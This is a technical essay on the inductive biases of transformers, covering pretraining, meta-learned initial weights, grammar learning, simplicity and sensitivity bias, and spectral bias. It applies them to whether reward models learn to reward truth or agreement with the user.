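*Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) considers the argument that pretraining gives a model what evolution gave human brains. The analogy has some appeal for reward models, which learn human preferences. Like a child's genes, a reward model's base model is given in advance, underlies all later learning, and is shared by many learners. Grimmer, a researcher at Yale, makes a similar comparison for meta-learning, a method that searches for starting weights from which a network learns quickly. Grimmer treats that search as a model of evolution and as a way to test nativist and empiricist strategies without favoring either.

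The analogy between pretraining and evolution breaks down because evolution gave humans the ability to learn any language, whereas pretraining on English text teaches English. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) distinguishes pretraining, which gives a network information that helps with a later task, from what it calls prior-training, which gives the network an inductive bias that it uses to learn new tasks. McCoy and Griffiths point out that if a pretrained model does well with few examples, nobody can tell whether its inductive bias or its earlier experience of the same material is responsible.

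Suppose an assistant corrects mistaken users after training on a few hundred human comparisons of responses. It may have learned from the comparisons to prefer true answers, or it may have picked up the habit from pretraining text in which people correct each other. In both cases, the pretrained weights act as an inductive bias because they aren't part of the feedback. But calling them innate would obscure the fact that developers who dislike a pretrained tendency can look for its source in the text and change the text.

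### What attention, position encoding and normalisation assume

A transformer represents each token, or fragment of text, as a list of numbers. Attention lets the model combine information from different tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which in this context is just another list of numbers. If Q, K and V collect these lists for all the tokens, and d is the length of a query, then

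Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they match. The softmax function turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the value lists. With only two tokens to attend to, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The same arithmetic turned a 2-point gap between two responses into a probability of 0.88.

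The formula doesn't use a token's position, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Buckner lists this property among the general-purpose biases of neural networks. Transformers therefore need position encodings, which add information about order. GPT models also let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Such choices affect how a model generalises. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy sequences of up to ten tokens. A standard model failed completely on longer sequences, but one with a different position encoding had some success.

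Layer normalisation keeps the numbers that represent each token in a workable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2). This builds in the assumption that the numbers' relative sizes matter more than their overall size.

None of these operations is specific to honesty, harm or approval, and the architecture can't favour such things by name. If we swapped the words "true" and "false" throughout the training text, and also swapped the random numbers that initially represent them, every later calculation would come out the same. The result would be the same model with the two words exchanged. Both sets of random numbers come from the same distribution, so the two arrangements are equally likely. Averaged over random starts, an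 untrained transformer therefore has no bias towards any particular word or towards what people use it to mean.

An architecture can still favour rules of a certain form. Transformers, for instance, lean towards functions of low sensitivity, which could help one value over another if the two differ in form. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) argues that language models are optimised twice, once when training adjusts the weights and again when developers keep the designs that do well on benchmarks. A surviving design may therefore suit language better than a typical learner would.

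Teney and colleagues found some direct evidence of this fit. They replaced two of the transformer's fixed mathematical functions with adjustable curves, optimised the curves for one task, froze them, and trained new models from scratch. On tasks such as four-digit addition, the new designs learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer, but most of the gains did not transfer to other algorithmic tasks. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small. The standard design therefore seems closer to ideal for language than for arithmetic. This bias towards language concerns patterns in sequences, and the study did not look for any effect on values.

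### How much the starting weights can do

An untrained transformer, whose weights are still random, already predicts some tokens far more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed 10,000 random sequences to untrained models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. One model with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token for 4 to 6 percent of the sequences. With a different random seed, the same design favoured another token, for up to 10 percent. The effect was far weaker in a small LLaMA-type model, whose most frequent prediction never reached 0.1 percent. Enough of the initial bias survives training to tell apart two models that differ only in their seed. Because the bias changes with the seed, however, it can't explain a value that many models share.

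Starting weights need not be random, however. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether well-chosen starting weights could make different architectures learn alike. They meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: plain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs), transformers, and LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Let θ be the starting weights and α a learned step size for each weight. For each task, the network takes one step of learning:

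θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight has its own step size, and ∇L_train is the gradient of the error on a few examples. Meta-training then adjusts the starting weights θ and the step sizes α to reduce the error that the weights after one step, θ′, produce on further cases from the same task, averaged over many tasks.

In one task, which resembled the approval table, the networks saw 16 objects that differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and had to learn a concept such as "red and small" from a few labelled objects. Labels for five different objects leave 2^11 = 2,048 possible labellings of the other 11, so the network's bias largely determines which one it learns. Another task used handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. The network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and had to classify new ones. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of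 the time. The table gives accuracy in percent after 200 steps of learning from random weights or one step from meta-learned weights.

| Task and starting weights | MLP | CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from 5 images, random | 63.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Concepts from 5 images, meta-learned | 82.3 | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Characters, random | 28.5 | 73.6 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
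| Characters, meta-learned on all training alphabets | 75.3 | 94.9 | 26.0 | 89.6 |
| Characters, meta-learned on ancient alphabets only | 60.1 | 89.8 | 10.7 | 55.4 |

With meta-learned weights, the gap between the best and worst architectures on concepts fell from about 8 points to 3.5. The transformer's improvement on characters was more striking, from barely above chance to within about five points of the CNN. Some architectural differences remained. LSTMs stayed poor at characters, and when meta-trained on ancient alphabets alone, the CNN lost only 5 points while the transformer lost 34, because convolution supplied a bias that the narrower data did not. The transformer lost nothing when meta-trained on just five European alphabets, so the kind of data mattered more than the number of alphabets.

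In the last task, networks had to infer a remainder function, such as the remainder after division by 6, from noisy values. Networks meta-trained on odd divisors did fairly well on even ones, but those meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 failed on divisors from 21 to 40, whatever their architecture. With 20 examples presented as images, the meta-learned transformer's mean squared error was about 80, compared with 49 for a transformer trained for ten steps from random weights. A meta-learned LSTM kept producing curves like those in its earlier training even when the examples clearly indicated a different function. Pretrained values could fail in the same way if the model treated unfamiliar feedback as an example of something it had already learned.

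Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except where a network has to generalise far beyond its earlier tasks. Their results are good evidence about what starting weights can do, but weaker evidence about ordinary pretraining, which rewards accurate prediction of text instead of fast learning. The networks were also tiny, and none of the tasks involved preferences.

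Studies of pretraining data support the same conclusion. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer trained to produce the right output after a trigger. It can learn either to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy what followed (an induction head) or to copy from a particular position. These solutions behave differently out of distribution, and the statistics of the training data determine which one the same architecture learns.

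*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews work on regression in which transformers pretrained on too few different tasks treat a new problem as one they have already seen, while those pretrained on enough tasks learn a nearly optimal general method. This breadth has a drawback, because there is a proven trade-off between coping with unfamiliar tasks and learning from few examples. The trade-off matters when feedback is sparse, because the developer has few examples.

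### Learning grammar from as much text as a child hears

Grammar offers a cleaner test of the architecture, because researchers can start from random weights and control everything the model reads. *How poor is the stimulus?* (Yedetore et al., 2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words that adults had spoken to children. It then tested whether the models had learned the rule behind Chomsky's argument, that an English question moves the auxiliary of the main clause rather than the first auxiliary in the sentence.

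For each test sentence, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the researchers built six candidate questions and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. The correct question was the second-rarest choice. The most common choice moved the wrong auxiliary, as in "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Only 26 percent of choices for LSTMs and 27 percent for transformers depended on clause structure alone.

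In another experiment, the networks were trained on 10,870 pairs to turn statements into questions. On ordinary held-out sentences, they almost always began the question with the right word, and transformers got the whole question right 87 percent of the time. On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, the networks followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the correct one. Sometimes they followed neither and chose a particular auxiliary regardless of its position. Pretraining on the whole corpus made transformers even less likely to use the correct rule.

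Yedetore and colleagues took this result as support for the view that learners need a bias towards hierarchical structure, though they allowed that some other general-purpose learner might succeed. The networks also received the adults' speech only as text, without intonation, visual context or a conversation partner. Models trained on large internet corpora had already done well on tests of the same rule, although differences in design make the comparison inexact.

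A later and larger study, *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026), complicates the earlier findings. It trained models on 10 to 100 million words, and the smaller datasets were mostly speech. Its test, POSH-BENCH, covers questions and three other phenomena. Islands are restrictions on what a question can ask about, like the one that rules out "What will Anna sell her car and?" Binding determines who "herself" refers to, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself". The contraction "wanna" is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

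A model passes an item if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table includes a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. For the 10-million-word column, the researchers removed the sentences that directly illustrate the correct rules.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 100M |
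|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 63.9 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 57.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 73.1 | 75.9 | 43.4 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

The transformers beat chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that innate syntax is not the only route to these generalisations. Removing the decisive sentences had no consistent effect, which suggests the models learned from indirect evidence in other sentences.

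Transformers did much worse on questions, the textbook case, than that summary suggests. They scored close to chance at every size, and the 5-gram model, which cannot represent a clause, did better. A score of 55 or 57 percent on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned clause structure. The binding results are better evidence for the transformer, whose score rose with more text while the 5-gram model stayed below chance.

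More training text improved scores on questions once there was enough of it. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the study's larger transformers but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent on questions and 95.1 percent on islands. It scored only 43.6 percent on "wanna", probably because people rarely write the word. Because the architecture was the same, the improvement from chance to mostly correct answers came from the amount and kind of text.

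Children need less language data than the models. In earlier studies, children's accuracy on questions was 38 percent between the ages of about three and four and a half, and 80 percent over the following year or so. Their accuracy on binding rose from 57.5 percent at around age four to 89.4 percent at six, while the models levelled off at about 75 percent even with 100 million words. The children produced sentences or acted them out, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the models', but their faster improvement suggests that children have some advantage.

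Yang and colleagues tried to supply it by adding three biases to a small transformer:

- Training on nested brackets before English, to encourage a weak preference for hierarchy.
- Steering attention to follow the grammatical structure of each sentence.
- Favouring nearby words at first and gradually relaxing this, to imitate a child's growing memory.

No single bias helped on every test. Steering attention gave the best results on general grammar tests. On POSH-BENCH, it helped with questions and binding, while combining the brackets with the memory limit helped with islands. Other researchers have also found that the bracket method may not work for the reason they expected. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, used artificial data of this general kind with models of up to 7 billion weights. It saved at least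 21 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining for a 3-billion-weight model, but the gains did not consistently come with better grammar judgments. Developers can therefore give a model a useful bias that differs from the one they intended.

It is still unclear how much of a model's success with grammar comes from its architecture. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats large models as an "empiricist existence proof" that learners can acquire syntax without innate grammar. This argument holds only if the transformer has no hidden bias towards grammar. In tests that Dupre cites, several kinds of network showed no preference for hierarchical rules. Chemla and Nefdt cite another experiment, in which transformers and LSTMs with attention preferred hierarchical rules on ambiguous data, while CNNs and LSTMs without attention preferred linear ones. Attention may therefore help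 models learn grammar, though it isn't enough for a model to learn how to form English questions from the amount of text a child encounters.

### From grammar to values

Some of these findings also apply to how models learn values. The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained were nearly perfect at starting ordinary questions but wrong on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. A reward model that had learned to reward agreement instead of truth would fail in the same way, on responses where the two differ. GPT-2's results also make pretraining a plausible explanation when two models with the same architecture generalise differently from the same feedback.

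A model that learns the right grammar from enough text won't necessarily learn the right values from it too. People agree less about morals than about grammar, so researchers have no comparable standard for judging a model's values.

Indirect evidence for grammar is also unusually plentiful. Honest and dishonest writers form questions in the same way, so almost every sentence a model reads supports the same rules of clause structure. Conduct in text varies much more. Writers correct their readers, flatter them, deceive them and describe other people doing all three, and a model has to handle every case to predict text well. Pretraining probably equips a model to recognise both truth and agreement with the reader, but that alone doesn't determine which it will favour when raters reward both.

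Grammar tests also measure something close to what pretraining optimises, since a model passes by assigning a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Probability is a worse guide to values, because when many writers share a false belief, the false statement may be more probable than the true one, and a model that ranks it higher is predicting text correctly. The influence of pretraining on values therefore needs separate tests, such as comparing reward models trained on the same preferences but built from different base models. Researchers have found that such reward models inherit differences from their base models.

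## Simplicity bias and the functions transformers find easy

A transformer's architecture can make some forms of rules easier to learn than others, even though an untrained transformer has no concept of honesty or flattery. The best-studied case is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with simple functions. This bias can affect which values a model learns because some of the rules that fit a set of human judgments are simpler than others. Which rules count as simple depends on the measure of simplicity, and common measures sometimes give different answers.

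Most experiments on simplicity bias use Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (ones and zeros) and return a single bit. The 256 approval rules are the Boolean functions of three bits. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits, or about 3 × 10^38 for seven bits.

### Three measures of simplicity

A function's description length is the length of its shortest full description. Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal form of this measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's output for every input. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers compress the list of outputs and measure the result. If 1 stands for approval and the eight kinds of answer are listed in the approval table's order, the rule "true" is 11001100 and "agrees" is 11000011. "True" looks slightly simpler because it repeats 1100, but swapping the table's last two rows with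 the two above them would make "agrees" look simpler. The choice of description language matters little for long lists of outputs, but it can determine which of two eight-output lists counts as simpler.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses description length to predict when a network will switch from a simple rule to a more complex one. This length is the number of bits needed to state the rule plus the number needed to record the data once the rule is known. If a complex rule takes 50 more bits to state but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter total after 500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features along the path the theory predicts. When two rules agree on all the feedback, the complex one saves nothing however many examples there are, so the theory always predicts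 that the network will learn the shorter rule.

Many different settings of a network's parameters (its weights) compute the same function. A function's share of parameter space is the probability that the network computes it when its weights are drawn at random. This share depends on the network as well as the function, so two architectures can give the same function very different shares.

A function's sensitivity is the number of single-input changes that would flip its output. It depends on what the inputs are, but not on a description language or a network.

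These measures can diverge widely. Parity, the function that checks whether a string contains an even number of ones, has a short description at any string length, but flipping any bit changes its answer, so no function is more sensitive. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but functions with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several more definitions of simplicity, such as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to learn a feature, and finds no consensus. Paren expects the definitions to agree closely except on carefully constructed functions. The approval rules are such functions, and some of the measures do rank them differently.

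### The share of weights behind each function

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and others at the University of Oxford explain simplicity bias by counting weights. In small networks, the share of parameter space behind a function f falls exponentially as its description gets longer:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the description length, estimated by compression, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the maximum share, so ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold. Similarly, someone typing random bits into a computer would produce a particular short program far more often than a particular long one. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a function can be simple and still have a small share.

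In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks generalise because of this bias. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance. The team weakened the simplicity bias of some networks by drawing their starting weights from a wider distribution. These networks made many more errors than those with the full bias when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

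Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so a bias offsets this growth only if it roughly halves each function's probability with each extra bit. In the strongly biased networks, the two effects cancelled, and random weights produced simple and complex functions about equally often. In the others, random weights produced mostly complex functions. A drawback of the strong bias was that the function training found most often was typically simpler than the target.

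Mingard and colleagues then used the shares to predict which functions training would produce. By Bayes' rule, a function's probability after training is proportional to its share if it fits all the training data, and is zero otherwise. An approximation based on this rule accurately predicted the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. If the same holds for reward models, the odds of training producing "true" rather than "agrees" equal the ratio of their shares, because both rules fit all the feedback.

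### Whether gradient descent does the work

In practice, researchers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the error, rather than by drawing weights at random. On a rival view, this process steers networks to functions that generalise. Supporters of the parameter-space account reply with the volume hypothesis, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes as the idea that gradient descent reaches solutions of a given quality about as often as random draws would. On this view, gradient descent may have further biases, but they explain less of why networks generalise.

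The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from direct comparisons of random sampling and gradient descent. An earlier version of the Oxford paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), cites a study of many datasets and architectures in which the two procedures had roughly the same probability of finding any given function. The Oxford team saw the same close match in its own seven-bit networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. If simple functions have large shares, a few random guesses are enough to find a simple target.

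Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied Guess & Check, a procedure that draws random weights until they fit the training data. They proved that Guess & Check generalises worse as a network gets wider (more units in each layer), where gradient descent can do better, but generalises better as a network gets deeper (more layers). Large transformers are both wide and deep, so these results don't settle which effect dominates in them.

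Changing the architecture provides another kind of evidence about where simplicity bias comes from. Most networks pass each unit's output through a fixed curve called an activation function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU with curves optimised for particular tasks. The new networks were still trained by gradient descent but learned more complex functions. Randomly nudging their trained weights also produced more complex functions. This is good evidence that simplicity bias is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent, at least in the small multilayer perceptrons they used.

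Neither account transfers directly to reward models. A reward model starts from pretrained weights, which are far from a random draw, and usually stays fairly close to them. Applying either account would require knowing what fraction of the weight settings near that starting point correspond to each value, and none of these studies measured that.

### The sensitivity of parity, majority and "first bit"

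Let x be a string of N bits, and let x^(i) be the same string with its ith bit flipped. The sensitivity of a function f at x is the number of flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x^(i))

The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings:

as(f) = (1 / 2^N) × Σ s(f, x)

For parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is N at every string and the average is N. "First bit" returns the first bit. Only flipping that bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is 1 at every string.

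Majority returns 1 if a string has more ones than zeros. With three bits, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. The other six strings have sensitivity 2. In 110, for example, flipping either of the ones changes the answer, but flipping the zero doesn't. The average is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. Among longer strings, only those with almost equal numbers of ones and zeros are sensitive, and the average grows like the square root of the string length N.

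| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 100 bits | Share of 100-bit strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 8 | about 84 percent |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column of the table turns out to matter more than the averages in the latest theory of what transformers can learn.

### Transformers and LSTMs

In 2022, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs, meaning how often flipping one input bit changes the output. They first drew weights at random and tested the resulting functions, mostly on strings of 20 bits. For a random Boolean function, about half of all flips change the output. The share was lower for both architectures, and much lower for transformers than for LSTMs when the weights came from a wide distribution. With the smaller starting weights that developers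 use in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap narrowed.

The researchers then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. These labels contain no pattern, so whatever a network does on other strings comes from its inductive bias. Both architectures learned gradually more sensitive functions during training. Once they had memorised every label, the transformers' functions were less sensitive than the LSTMs'.

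Transformers and LSTMs also differed when there was a pattern to find. In one task, the label was the parity of 4 particular bits out of 40, and the network had to learn from 30,000 examples which 4 bits mattered. Transformers learned the rule, even when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted all the training data but stayed near 50 percent accuracy on new strings. When the label was instead the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled.

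Bhattamishra and colleagues don't claim that low sensitivity explains the transformers' success on the 4-bit task. Transformers failed when the rule involved 5 bits out of 100. On two datasets of film reviews, transformers did not consistently learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, and the two did equally well on some tasks with strings of varying length. The study is therefore good evidence about fixed-length bit strings but weak evidence about text.

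### Why long inputs exclude "first bit"

Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin published a theory of this bias in 2024, and *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extends it. The transformers they study read the answer from a token at the end of the string, which gathers information from the bits through attention. If the weights have a maximum size, no bit in a string of N bits can receive more than a fixed multiple of 1/N of the attention. Flipping one bit therefore affects the answer less as strings get longer, unless something magnifies the effect.

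Layer normalisation can magnify small differences when the standard deviation it divides by is tiny. For example, it turns the list (1, 1.001, 1.002) into roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2), which magnifies the differences about 1,200 times. This lets transformers represent parity, but the weights have to keep the standard deviation close to zero in the right places. Only a tiny region of parameter space does that, so a small random change to the weights will usually move them out of it.

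Practical models limit the magnification by adding a small constant, ε, to the variance before taking its square root. With ε = 0.00001, a common choice, one layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most 1/√ε, or about 316, so the list above becomes only about (−0.3, 0, 0.3). Kövér and colleagues proved that when ε is above zero, no setting of the weights can compute a non-constant function on arbitrarily long strings. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded and that the answer must clear a fixed margin of confidence.

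The proof rules out majority as well as parity, but it implies little about strings of ordinary length. For a two-layer model with ε = 0.00001, the bound on a single bit's effect is about 10^10 / N, ignoring other constants, so it becomes restrictive only for strings of billions of bits.

Their main theorem covers the case where ε is exactly zero, so that there is no limit on the magnification. Let D be the number of numbers that represent each token and L the number of layers. If the weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region, then with probability 1 the transformer has at least

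N^((D − 1) / (2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0, for every sufficiently large N. The team proved the same for some Gaussian distributions. A function with fewer such strings than this has a zero share of parameter space for long inputs. Particular settings of the weights might still compute it, but a random draw will almost surely miss them.

"First bit" falls under this theorem because its sensitivity is exactly 1 at every string, never 0. However long the input, the answer always depends on one bit. Majority has a higher average sensitivity, which had suggested that it was harder than "first bit". But for most strings, flipping any single bit leaves majority's answer unchanged, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority has a positive share.

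In practice, transformers learn "first bit" easily. Kövér and colleagues trained models on strings of 100 bits, and all those trained on "first bit" or majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only beyond some unstated length. For a model with 768 numbers per token and 12 layers, the formula requires about N^27 insensitive strings of length N. Until N passes about 207, there are fewer than N^27 strings in total, so the theorem can't apply to such a model at shorter lengths.

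Most Boolean functions have insensitive strings, but random transformers are even more likely to have them. Kövér and colleagues calculated that a function drawn at random from all those on long strings has about a 63 percent chance of having at least one, while a random transformer is certain to. In their experiments, untrained transformers had far more insensitive strings than the theorem guarantees, and the bias persisted after training. But the theorem itself concerns random weights, and its relevance to trained models depends on the link between parameter space and training that Alexander and colleagues dispute for wide networks.

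### Sensitivity of the sixteen approval rules

We can also rank the sixteen approval rules that fit the rater's feedback by their sensitivity. The inputs are now truth, agreement and length, so each of the eight kinds of answer has three neighbours, each differing from it in one feature.

The feedback doesn't cover answers that are true but disagree with the rater. Making such an answer agree turns it into a kind the rater approves, while making it false turns it into one the rater rejects. Exactly one of these changes therefore flips the verdict, whichever verdict a rule gives the original answer. The same is true of the other three unseen kinds, so under every rule, changing truth or agreement flips the verdict between exactly four pairs of neighbours.

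The rules differ only in how they respond to length. Length never matters among the covered kinds of answer. Among the unseen kinds, a rule may treat long and short answers differently when they are true and unwelcome, when they are false and welcome, in both cases or in neither, and each difference adds one pair. Each pair counts twice, once from each side, and there are eight kinds of answer, so the average sensitivity is the number of pairs times 2/8.

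| Where length changes the verdict | Number of rules | Pairs that differ | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One of the two unseen cases | 8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Both unseen cases | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

The four rules with the lowest sensitivity are "true", "agrees", "both" and "either". A bias towards low average sensitivity therefore disfavors the twelve rules that also depend on length, but it doesn't favor any of the remaining four over the others. By this measure, an assistant that corrects its users is as simple as one that flatters them.

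Other measures separate the four, but not helpfully. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) examines a bias of random networks towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same output. Entropy here is 1 bit when a function returns 1 for half of its inputs, and less when the split is uneven. "True" and "agrees" each approve four of the eight kinds of answer, so their entropy is 1. "Both" approves two and "either" approves six, so theirs is 0.81. The four rules that depend most on length also have an entropy of 1, so "true" ranks no higher on this measure than the most contrived rules in the set.

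Counting the inputs of sensitivity 0 also favors "both" and "either", which have two each, over "true" and "agrees", which have none. This is a poor reason to expect transformers to learn "both" or "either", because "true" and "agrees" each depend on a single feature, as "first bit" does, and transformers learn "first bit" easily at moderate lengths. No measure that ignores what the features mean can distinguish "true" from "agrees", because swapping the two features turns one rule into the other.

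These calculations also assume that the network receives truth, agreement and length as ready-made inputs, when it actually receives tokens. Changing one digit of a date can make a true answer false, while adding one word hardly changes the answer's length. A rule about length is therefore probably less sensitive to token changes than a rule about truth, so the bias could favour length. How far this happens depends on whether pretraining has already given the model something like a feature for truth.

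### When the bias hurts

Simplicity bias helps when the target function is simple, but some useful targets are not simple. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions on several kinds of task. For image classification, the search produced functions much like those already in use, so the standard bias seems close to ideal there. It was less suitable for tabular data, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Standard networks generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and the new activation functions closed the gap. On 22 algorithmic tasks, a single activation function optimised for all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 percent.

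One of their experiments closely resembles the ambiguity between "true" and "agrees". Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which could predict the label. The standard network relied on the digits, which were simpler. When only the photograph was informative, the network was no more accurate than the 10 percent expected from guessing. A different activation function shifted the network towards the photographs, although with enough further training the network came to rely mainly on simple features again. The researchers found this function using images in which only the photograph predicted the label. A developer who had judgments that separate truth from agreement could train on them directly.

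Noise can also make a simple but wrong rule look right. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits at random before showing it to the network. They tested whether the network would still learn the original rule and apply it correctly to clean strings. For majorities of an odd number of bits, the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned a parity of 4 bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs.

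Those functions are unusual in that the original rule is also the best way to predict the label from a noisy string. For most functions, the best rule for noisy strings is less sensitive than the original. A random function of n relevant bits has an average sensitivity of about n/2. By the formula Peters and colleagues derive, the best predictor has an average sensitivity of about 0.43n if 10 percent of the bits are wrong, and 0.24n if 30 percent are. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of a few bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but typically failed on clean ones.

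A transformer could fail in this way just by minimising its error, without any simplicity bias. Peters and colleagues therefore used a function for which a much simpler rule did about equally well on noisy strings. The transformers still converged on the simpler rule, even though it had little advantage in accuracy. Adding a penalty for low sensitivity to the training loss let them learn the original function, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs also failed to learn the function, because they memorised the noisy data. The experiment is fairly direct evidence that simplicity bias can determine which of two rules a transformer learns when the data barely distinguish them.

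Paren found a similar trade-off between transformers and multilayer perceptrons trained on parities of different sizes. The transformers were more robust to noise than the perceptrons, but had trouble learning complex features even when these predicted the label perfectly. Under a fixed training budget, giving the transformers more distinct examples sometimes lowered their accuracy because they learned more slowly. The perceptrons improved steadily with more data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different learning rates and safeguards against overfitting.

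### Moral rules with many exceptions

None of these experiments involved moral rules, so any conclusion about such rules is an inference. Many moral rules have exceptions, which a network biased towards low sensitivity might be slow to learn. Based on the arithmetic, whether it is slow seems to depend on the kind of exception.

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe a situation, including whether the answer is honest, and a rule approves exactly the honest answers. A rule's average sensitivity is the number of single-feature changes that flip its verdict, averaged over all situations. Here it is 1, because only a change in honesty flips the verdict. Reversing the verdict in one of the 1,024 possible situations raises the number of such changes there from one to nine. Including the effect on neighbouring situations, which differ by one feature, this raises the average sensitivity by 1/64.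 Sixty-four such exceptions, no two of them neighbours, would reverse the verdict in about 6 percent of situations and double the rule's average sensitivity.

A broad exception can leave a rule's average sensitivity unchanged. "Approve an answer if it is honest or if a life is at stake" has the same form as "either", with an average sensitivity of 1, and so does the rule "approve an answer if it is honest". If transformers favour low sensitivity, they should learn one broad exception more easily than dozens of narrow ones. A person who gave many careful, specific judgments might then get a model that had learned the general rule but not the details.

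Noise would make this worse. Suppose an exception applies only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds half the time. If the data misstate each condition a quarter of the time, then all three really hold in only 0.75^3, or 42 percent, of the cases where they appear to, so ignoring the exception gives the better prediction even in those cases. A model trained on such data would gain no accuracy by learning the exception, and would get clear cases of it wrong.

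Language models do learn exceptions that appear often enough in their training data. English has well over a hundred irregular verbs, and large models conjugate them correctly. In the terms Marty and colleagues use, adding a common exception to the rules shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rules. Exceptions to moral rules are probably much rarer in preference data than irregular verbs are in text, so a reward model may have to rely on what its base model learned about those exceptions in pretraining.

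## Spectral bias and the patterns learned first

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. It affects the order in which a network learns, whereas simplicity bias affects which rule it ends up with. The order matters for preference data because reward models often train only briefly, as Banerjee's scoring layers did, and may never learn a pattern that takes a hundred times as long as the others. When two patterns fit the feedback equally well, the one the network learns faster ends up with more influence on the score.

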